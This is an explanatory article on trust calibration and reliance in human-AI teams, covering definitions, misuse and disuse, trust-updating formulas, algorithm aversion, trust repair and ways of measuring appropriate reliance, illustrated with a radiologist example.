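# Trust calibration and integration in human-AI teams

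## What trust, reliance and a human-AI team are

Research on human-AI teams studies people who do a job together with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Much of it concerns the point at which a person has to accept or override the system's recommendation. For example, a radiologist might see nothing alarming on a mammogram where the AI has marked a small patch of tissue as suspicious. Recalling the patient could lead to an unnecessary biopsy if the patch is harmless, but dismissing the mark could delay treatment by months if it is a tumour. The radiologist cannot inspect the calculation behind the mark, and she has other scans to read.

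Her situation raises two questions. Does her trust in the system match how good it is on scans like this one? And do she and the system work as one unit, or is she a doctor with a second opinion on the screen? The answers can differ. A radiologist may know exactly how often the system errs and still gain nothing from it, because it errs on the same scans as she does. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) developed a fairly settled vocabulary for trust by studying autopilots and factory controllers, well before today's AI. There is much less agreement about what makes a person and a machine one unit, and researchers who study judgment, teams, industrial control and cognition each apply their own test.

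### Trust as an attitude

Many researchers start from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 paper, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation where they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person acting on the trusting person's behalf. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. The radiologist would not need to trust the marks if she could verify each one in a second, or if her diagnosis did not depend on them. Trust guides people when they cannot fully understand a machine, so it matters more as machines become more complex.

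Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but other researchers have defined it differently. The psychologist Julian Rotter treated it as an expectation that one can rely on another's word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in the definition that management researchers cite most, called it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Others defined it as the state of risk that a person ends up in. Lee and See organise these definitions using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

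For the radiologist, the chain might start with her belief that the system caught most tumours in her hospital's trial. From that belief and others she forms an attitude, which is her trust. She then intends to look again at every patch the system marks, but at the end of a long shift she may not. What she does is her behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output or letting the AI act, whatever one's attitude.

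Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a radiologist who thinks a system is poor will still rely on it if hospital rules require her to recall every patient it flags. Counting how often people accept advice therefore measures reliance, but cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or self-doubt.

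Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. It is what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See trace trust to what people learn about how well a system performs, how it works and what it is for. That information can be wrong or out of date, so trust can rise or fall without any change in the system.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app into a flooded lane is misusing it, and a tenant who removes a smoke alarm's battery because burnt toast keeps setting it off is disusing the alarm.

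Relying too much on automation can cause serious accidents. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe some paper mills that lost part of the benefit of automated controllers because operators rejected them.

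The smoke alarm is typical. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and explain that designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events, often ignoring how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a real fault. In a million checks it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator who learns from this experience to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly, but will still miss the fault when the alarm is right.

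Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people who must work with it. The term is useful because calling a problem "misuse" can blame the wrong person. If a radiologist accepts the AI's marks without checking them because the clinic doubled her list when the AI arrived, "misuse" describes her behaviour accurately, but the responsibility lies with the clinic.

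The goal on this account is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lee and See admit that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, because a person can also rely on the AI partially, as when the radiologist looks again at the marked patch but does not recall the patient.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Someone who expects a weather app to be right about rain nine days in ten has calibrated trust if it is right that often. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"), which may lead to disuse.

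Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from poor. If the same person trusts the app's forecast for ten days ahead almost as much as its forecast for tomorrow, resolution is low, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. For example, the radiologist's system might be right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of dense ones, and she might see equal numbers of each. If she trusts it on every scan as if it were right 80% of the time, her trust matches its average accuracy, but she undertrusts it on clear scans and overtrusts it on dense ones. Matching the average helps her little because she makes decisions about single scans.

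Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function and mode of a system separately. For example, a driver may trust her car to keep its distance from the car in front but not to stay in its lane. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole car. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. The same driver trusts the distance-keeping less once heavy snow starts to cover the sensor, and trusts it again when the snow clears. Lee and See expect people with high specificity of both kinds to be more likely to hold the right level of trust in a particular component at a particular time. For the radiologist, that would mean knowing how well the system reads dense tissue on the scanner that the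 clinic installed last week, which is hard to know.

### What makes an AI a teammate

Everything so far applies even if the AI is only an instrument, since people can overtrust an autopilot. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone to show where an AI might become more than an instrument. A pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which the drone replaced a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on both machines. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and believe that it will help when something unplanned happens.

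Lyons and colleagues call the autopilot automation, technology that does a narrow, well-defined job within limits set by its designers. They define autonomy as technology that can make decisions independently of human control, adapt to situations nobody designed it for, and direct its own actions to some degree. They treat autonomy as what makes a machine a potential teammate, but concede that all machines are algorithmic, so the distinction between automation and autonomy depends on how the person working with the machine sees it.

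Most definitions require more than autonomy. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found only one elaborate definition in the literature they reviewed, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues' definition of "human-autonomy teaming". It requires humans and autonomous agents to depend on one another in both activity and outcomes, to have distinct roles, and to pursue a common goal. The humans must also recognise the machine as a team member. The definition also sets a minimum level of autonomy, which *What's in a Name?* (2026) gives as level five on the scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, so an AI that only makes recommendations does not qualify.

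Few researchers are that explicit. Berretta and colleagues mapped the citation links among recent papers and read 45 of the best-connected ones. Nearly all used "teaming", "collaboration" and similar words without defining them. Berretta and colleagues define teaming as a process in which people and partly autonomous systems with complementary capabilities work interdependently toward a common goal and change roles as the task requires. This takes communication, shared awareness of the situation and trust. Because the definition includes trust, a pair that coordinates well but warily would, oddly, not count as a team.

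For a group to count as a human-AI team, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, require only that people and AI agents work interdependently toward shared objectives. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) reports Hughes and Habli's view that a teammate differs from a tool in how long the interaction lasts, because real teams work together more than once.

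So whether the radiologist has a teammate depends on the definition. After three years with the same system, she might meet Hughes and Habli's criterion. She would not meet O'Neill's, since the system only recommends. Even the looser definition of Gonzalez and colleagues may not apply, because she depends on the system's output but it does not depend on hers. Her case is common. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent works on AI in decision support and concluded that the systems remain largely passive. In one of those works, people who used a language model to find themes in large bodies of text liked it but still saw it as a tool, because it had little agency and the interaction was one-way.

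According to *Working with Agentic `Teammates'*, studies that do call the AI a teammate have mostly used chatbots serving a single person, video game bots, or a human who secretly played the AI's part. Their results may carry over to an AI agent that joins a working team for months, but that is an assumption.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the word "teammate", and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a set of essays on the question. Lyons and colleagues defend the word. They argue that people evolved to cooperate in hunting and war, and that treating a machine as a teammate lets people draw on those habits when they depend closely on it and cannot predict its actions. Berretta and colleagues expect employees to accept an AI more readily as a teammate, and they want the idea of a team to make designers attend to the needs of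 the people in it. Gonzalez and colleagues value the word because using it forces a team to settle who has authority and who answers for the result, and they deny that it implies human-like agency. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an exchange among human-factors researchers, one contributor compared machine teammates to working animals such as dogs, which can be members of a team without being in charge of it or resembling people.

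The best-known critic of treating AI as a teammate is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. As *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recounts, he offers designers four other images: the "supertool" that amplifies what a person intends, the remotely operated "tele-bot", the "active appliance" that runs itself within clear limits, as a washing machine does, and the control centre from which people oversee automated systems. In each, it is clear who is responsible. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports an argument that Shneiderman takes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: designers who picture a teammate will imitate human abilities and neglect what computers are distinctively good at, such as searching huge databases. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM, for *Can AI Make the Team*, that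 the word "partner" wrongly humanizes AI, because people's feelings must be considered while only the answers matter with AI.

Sarkar (2023) objects on moral grounds to the related word "collaboration". He argues that using it gives the machine credit for work that people did, many of them disadvantaged workers in the Global South, and hides an often exploitative relation between those who make AI and those who use it. He considers "tool" or "instrument" more accurate and fairer. The psychological arguments for "teammate" don't answer this objection, because a word can help users cooperate and still misdescribe who did the work.

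The two camps disagree less about control than their vocabulary suggests. Shneiderman's approach allows AI to be described as a teammate as long as humans keep final authority, and Gonzalez and colleagues insist that ethical authority must stay with humans. Much of the remaining dispute is about how the word "teammate" affects people who hear it, which can be tested.

*What's in a Name?* reports such a test. In one experiment, 505 students read about a work team that was gaining a new AI system, described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" credited the system with more agency and more conscious experience. Through the added agency, the label slightly raised how useful and easy to work with they expected the AI to be, and how willing they were to interact with it (by about 0.1 on each rating). But after controlling for perceived agency and experience, the "teammate"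 label lowered the same three ratings by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35. Without these controls, the label's correlation with two of the three ratings was not significant.

These were students imagining a colleague, so the result is weak evidence about people who have worked beside a system for a year. A survey in the same paper is more relevant to them. Among 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who saw their AI as a teammate also tended to accept it more. But a manager may not increase acceptance by calling an AI a teammate. People may come to see an AI as a teammate because it has served them well, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot rule this out. Another reason for caution is that people become less willing to adopt an AI as its share of the responsibility grows, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, though visible competence and a human override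 soften the drop.

A person can trust and rely on an AI without the two doing good work together, so researchers also compare the pair's performance with each member's. Human augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. If a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, the AI reads 90, and the two together read 86, the AI has augmented her, but it would have made fewer mistakes alone. Gonzalez and colleagues, who call the evidence for synergy mixed, use the word "complementarity" for synergy itself. The word is more useful for the differences in knowledge or skill that make synergy possible, because a person and an AI can have those differences and still combine their judgments badly.

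## How trust in an AI system forms and changes

A radiologist has some level of trust in a new AI system before it marks any scans, perhaps because a colleague praised it or because she disliked the one it replaced. Over the following weeks she sees it catch a tumour she had missed and flag a harmless cyst, and her trust changes. Lee and See model this as a loop. Information about the system shapes a person's trust, trust influences how much she relies on the system, and her reliance determines much of the information she gets next.

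### What people base their trust on

Lee and See divide the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A radiologist might know that an AI system caught most tumours in a trial (performance), that it compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones (process), and that its designers meant it for routine screening and not for examining a lump the patient has already found (purpose).

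Performance, process and purpose, Lee and See's three bases of trust in automation, correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identify as the bases of trust between people. The match is loosest for purpose, because a machine has no intentions towards its user. Lee and See argue, however, that its designers had intentions, and that people tend to attribute motives to sophisticated machines, especially ones that speak.

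Trust based on several kinds of information is steadier than trust based on one. Suppose the system misses a tumour in dense tissue. A radiologist who knows only its overall accuracy can conclude only that it is worse than she thought. If she also knows why it is less accurate on dense tissue, she can lower her trust on dense scans and leave it unchanged on clear ones. Lee and See report two findings that fit this. Operators lost more trust over a small fault with unpredictable effects than over a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

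Lee and See think that trust in a machine follows whatever information is available at the time, rather than developing in fixed stages. The psychologist Bonnie Muir had proposed that it grows as trust between romantic partners does, from predictability through dependability to faith. When she and Neville Moray tested this in 1996 on operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, they found the reverse, with faith coming first. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The conflicting results are hard to explain with any theory of fixed stages, but they are consistent with Lee and See's view.

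### Reasoning, category and feeling

People can form trust from the same information in different ways. On the analytic route, a radiologist weighs evidence, for example by estimating how often the system errs and how serious an error would be. On the analogical route, she judges the system by its category or reputation, such as when she trusts it because a regulator approved it or because it comes from the firm that made the clinic's excellent scanner. On the affective route, her trust depends on feelings, such as lingering unease after the system misses something serious.

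Lee and See consider feeling the strongest of these influences on trust. In their model, feeling affects which evidence a person notices and how she interprets it, and this effect is stronger than the effect of her analysis on her feeling. They base this partly on a gambling experiment in which healthy people began to avoid risky choices before they could say which choices were risky, and their skin showed signs of emotion before they chose. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did neither, although their reasoning was intact. The experiment shows that emotion guides decisions about gambles, but applying that result to decisions about machines relies on analogy.

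A system's reputation can affect how people respond to it. People respond more slowly to a warning system that often raises false alarms, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this delay. A rumour among colleagues might therefore change how a radiologist treats an AI system's marks, even if she has its error rates in front of her.

### How the loop locks

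A radiologist who distrusts an AI system will probably not use it, so she sees little that could change her mind. This may be why operators' trust did not fully recover when Lee and Moray made an automatic controller more reliable in 1992. Many had gone back to manual control and could not see that the controller now worked. This feedback loop can also magnify small differences. Of two operators who start with nearly equal trust, one might have just enough to switch the automation on and come to trust it through use, while the other works by hand and never sees how well it performs.

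How much a person's reliance on automation limits what they can learn about it depends on what the automation does. An operator can watch an automatic pump controller work only while it is controlling the pump. A radiologist whose system only marks scans can still see the marks when she doesn't rely on them. But to learn from them, she must also find out whether she or the system was right, and a biopsy result may take a week. She may learn of a missed tumour only at the next screening.

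High trust can also reinforce itself, because people check a trusted system less, miss its occasional faults, and so trust it more. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks overlooked its failures, though people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices. In a later flight simulation, returning the monitoring task to the person for ten minutes substantially improved how well they detected failures afterwards. A clinic could similarly have radiologists read some scans without the AI, which would also give them a fresh sense of their own error rate.

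### Trust set against self-confidence

People's own error rates matter because, when deciding whether to rely on a machine, they consider both how much they trust it and how it compares with themselves. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run three parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to work by hand when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and to use the controllers when the reverse was true. A time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use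 of the controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone explain less, because that figure includes the effect of the bias.

Lee and See mention a test of an in-car navigation aid that sometimes made errors. After the errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in the aid and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar city. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that researchers had modelled on their own behaviour and that performed exactly as well.

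People can rely on an AI system too much or too little even when their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. A radiologist may know that a system reads 90 scans in 100 correctly. If she believes she reads 95 correctly but actually reads 80, she will override the system too often. Telling her more about the AI would not help, because she is wrong about her own accuracy.

### Which factors move trust most

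Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which may reflect age, culture or personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how hard the task is and how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, from before and during its use.

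People with high dispositional trust can be better at detecting automation failures. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a question for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how capable a system is.

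*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), the first meta-analysis of trust in robots, found that trust was more closely related to what the robot did than to who was using it. It pooled correlations from 10 studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The robot's performance, which includes its reliability and false-alarm rate, correlated with trust at 0.34, so it accounted for only about 12% of the differences in trust. The correlations for characteristics of the person (0.09) and the environment (0.11) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result for personal characteristics rests on few studies, and Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that it could change. Their pooled experiments, from 11 papers, gave an overall effect of 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large, so manipulating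 the right factor can shift trust considerably.

Later work on AI found that personal characteristics do matter. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) analysed 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, and found that characteristics of the human, the AI and the context all significantly predicted trust. The AI's reliability was a predictor, but so was how humanlike it seemed (anthropomorphism), which may be unrelated to how well it works. Hancock, a co-author, called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" in *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk to the US National Academies, and warned that designers could use the findings to raise trust even in malevolent systems.

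Making an AI more humanlike may not reliably affect trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes several experiments that found no effect, or found one only under certain conditions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI* (2025) found a positive correlation between explainability and trust, but it varied widely between studies.

The largest of these syntheses, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that an AI's capability, role, scope of expertise and anthropomorphism all influenced whether people accepted it. But acceptance, like reliance, can differ from trust.

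### A formula for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned learned trust into a formula. They represent a person's trust after each task as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers set its shape. The first, a, stands for the evidence in the system's favour and the second, b, for the evidence against it. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

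trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount s to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount f to b. The starting values of a and b represent the person's initial trust. Suppose the radiologist starts with a = 6 and b = 4, and a failure counts twice as much for her as a success, so s = 1 and f = 2.

| What happens | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
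| One failure | 11 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Six more successes | 17 | 6 | 0.74 |

Five successes raised her trust by 0.13, and one failure reversed about two thirds of that gain. She then needed six more successes to recover the loss. Later failures lower her trust less because a and b are larger by then. After 90 successes and 10 failures from the same starting point, a is 96 and b is 24, so her trust is 0.80. One more failure lowers it only to 0.79.

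The formula also gives the level at which her trust settles. Let r be the system's reliability, the share of tasks that it gets right. After a large number n of tasks there have been about r·n successes and (1 − r)·n failures, so a has grown by r·n·s and b by (1 − r)·n·f. The starting values become negligible, n cancels, and trust approaches

r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

With s = 1, f = 2 and r = 0.9, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If failures and successes had equal weight, it would be 0.9, the system's actual reliability. So a person who gives failures double weight will keep undertrusting the system no matter how long she uses it. The gap is wider for less reliable systems. At a reliability of 0.7 her trust settles at 0.54, while at 0.99 it settles at 0.98.

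This assumes that her trust rating is an estimate of how often the system is right, but she may not mean it that way. If a missed tumour does far more harm than a correct mark does good, she may reasonably give failures extra weight, given how vulnerable she is. This would be an error only if she then treated the lower rating as the system's accuracy.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see only one of the two tasks at a time. The drones' threat alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first fitted the model to the other 38 people, then adjusted it using that person's first ten ratings and every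 tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for the kind of time-series model that Lee and Moray used and 0.139 for a third model. But Guo and Yang removed behavioural information from the other two models so that all three used only the drones' performance, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

For most participants, the fitted f was larger than the fitted s, meaning that failures changed their trust more than successes did. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found the same asymmetry in a different task, in which 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they made a choice, got a recommendation from an automated aid and then chose again.

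Not everyone updates their trust this way. Guo and Yang call the people who fitted the model "Bayesian decision makers", but they also found "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust on nearly every trial, even after runs of successes.

The formula also doesn't account for the order of events. Five successes followed by a failure produce the same trust as a failure followed by five successes. But Lee and See cite evidence that people trusted and relied on automation less when it started out unreliable and then improved, and that trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. One reason may be that people stop using a system after a bad start and so don't see it improve, whereas the formula assumes they see every outcome. Suppose the radiologist believes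 she is right 70% of the time and uses the system only while she trusts it more than herself. In the table, a single failure takes her trust from 0.73 to 0.65, so she stops. If she then sees no more of its results, a and b don't change, and her trust stays at 0.65 even if the developer releases a nearly perfect version.

Failures that a user doesn't notice raise her trust. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and she gives each failure she notices twice the weight of a success. If she notices only half the errors and counts the rest as successes, her trust settles at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90, which matches the system's reliability only by coincidence. If she notices one error in four, her trust settles at about 0.95 and she overtrusts the system, even though she still gives noticed failures double weight.

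Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant and that each task either succeeds or fails, with the result known at once, which limits how far their trust model applies to chatbots. A language model's answer can be half right, its user may discover the error weeks later or never, and the provider may replace the system without the user noticing. The 100 trials also took only about an hour, so they provide little evidence about trust that builds up over months at work.

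### Trust after a failure

After a single temporary fault, trust usually falls and then recovers as the system performs well again. Lee and See report this pattern, and also that trust in a system with a permanent fault keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Most of each rise or fall happens immediately and the rest is spread over later trials, so people may still be wary of a system after it has recovered.

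The best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors comes from *Algorithm aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the effect. Across five experiments, participants saw forecasts being made by a statistical model, a human, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

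Algorithm aversion means that people penalise a machine more than a human for similar errors. This is a stronger claim than the one in Guo and Yang's formula, where failures weigh more than successes, which could be equally true of how people judge a colleague. One proposed reason for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be perfect, so the first error comes as a shock. It also matters whether people have seen the errors. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Their participants had mostly not watched the algorithm fail, so this finding is compatible with algorithm aversion.

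Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may make people feel better about the algorithm without improving the forecasts.

A machine's response to its own mistake can also affect trust. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested 319 people with a robot that guided them through a virtual office evacuation after making a mistake. An apology or a promise to do better could restore trust when the robot next asked the person to follow it, but not immediately after the mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making errors. None fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy,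 and denials worked worst.

In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020), Ewart de Visser and colleagues propose that people and robots build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks with each good or bad act between them. A robot with plenty of it can make a mistake without losing much trust, so the same failure can do more damage in one relationship than in another. In Guo and Yang's formula, a long record also reduces the trust lost after a failure, but only task results count toward that record. De Visser and colleagues' goodwill can also come from how the robot behaves, for instance whether it admits its errors. An experiment could separate the two ideas by giving two robots identical task records, having only one admit its mistakes, and comparing how much trust each loses at the next failure. The 2020 paper is theoretical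 and does not include such a test.

De Visser and colleagues argue that robots should dampen trust as well as repair it, because restoring trust helps only when the person's trust is too low. If an apology raises the radiologist's trust in a system that will repeat its error, it leaves her worse off than no apology would. The risk seems greater with language models, which can apologise fluently after every correction without becoming more reliable. How far people's trust in a language model recovers after it apologises is an open question, because the experiments on updating and repair described here used automated plants, decision aids, drones and robots, and the 2025 syntheses cover AI in general.

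## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

A person's trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so measuring trust alone cannot show whether it is calibrated. If the radiologists at a hospital rate their trust in a new AI at 6 out of 7 on average, that could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how well the AI reads their scans. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept the 96 that compared people's trust with the system's ability in some way. Only two of the 96 were about medicine, because many medical studies tried to raise trust without checking whether the system's ability justified it.

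### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, which typically asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that they can trust the AI or that it gives reliable support. Sixteen of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed used the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues. Some others used a single question of their own, which interrupts people less but measures trust less reliably. Many established scales have separate questions about performance, process and purpose, but researchers rarely analyse the answers separately. This loses useful information, since a radiologist who doubts the AI's accuracy needs different help from one who doubts that it was designed for patients like hers.

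Researchers have to compare people's trust ratings with the system's ability. Most often they give some people a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and call trust calibrated if the reliable system gets higher ratings. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, this shows only that people rank the systems correctly. If people rate a system that is right 90% of the time at 6 and one that is right 60% of the time at 5, they may still overtrust the weaker one.

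Other researchers change a system's reliability and record how closely each person's trust follows it. This comes closer to measuring resolution, but a person whose trust swings widely may be overreacting to small changes.

A more direct method is to subtract the system's actual performance from the person's rating. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 418 people in the UK, who each saw an AI assess 15 skin lesions for signs of melanoma. After each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with measures of the AI's performance, including its accuracy on the cases each person had seen. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

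Participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. This makes it more reasonable to read a trust rating as an estimate of how often the AI is right, as the subtraction requires. But it also suggests that these ratings miss part of what Lee and See mean by trust, since a person can think an AI is accurate and still not want to depend on it when a mistake would be serious.

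### Agreement, switching and delegation

Researchers can also watch what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight measured how often a person's final decision matched the AI's advice (the agreement fraction), and eight measured how often people changed their first answer after seeing the advice (the switch fraction).

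Delegation is a third kind of behaviour, in which a person lets the AI act without seeing its output first. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers worked out how many images it made sense to delegate, given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, so they could count 18 delegated images as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. But people may delegate to save effort, so the count may not reflect their trust.

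People's questionnaire answers often don't match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that people's behaviour changed but their reported trust did not. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. People adopted correct advice more often when the AI highlighted the words behind it, but their average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 without highlighting. People who trusted the AI more tended to follow it more, whether it was right or wrong, but the effect was small.

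### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Suppose a radiologist's final decisions match the AI's on 88 of 100 scans. This could mean that she defers to it, or that she and the AI usually reach the same conclusion independently.

Researchers need to know which advice people follow as well as how often they follow it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which an AI is right seven times. A person who follows the AI seven times gets all ten decisions right if she follows only the correct advice, but four right if she follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones. Someone who follows 70% of the advice at random would be right 58% of the time on average. All three people follow the AI equally often, so a researcher who compared that rate with the AI's 70% accuracy would call each of them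 well calibrated.

Counting correct reliance decisions is better, but the total can still mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people follow right advice and override wrong advice. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so people most likely just followed the AI a little more, which raises the total if the AI is usually right.

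### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues deal with these problems by having people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right.
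- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept her answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always relies appropriately scores 1 on both. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each read the same 100 scans and decide whether to recall each patient. Alone, she is right on 70 and the AI is right on 80. The table shows her results after she sees the AI's advice, assuming her RAIR is 0.7 and her RSR is 0.6.

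| Before she sees the advice | Scans | Right afterwards | Right with perfect reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI is right | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Only she is right | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |

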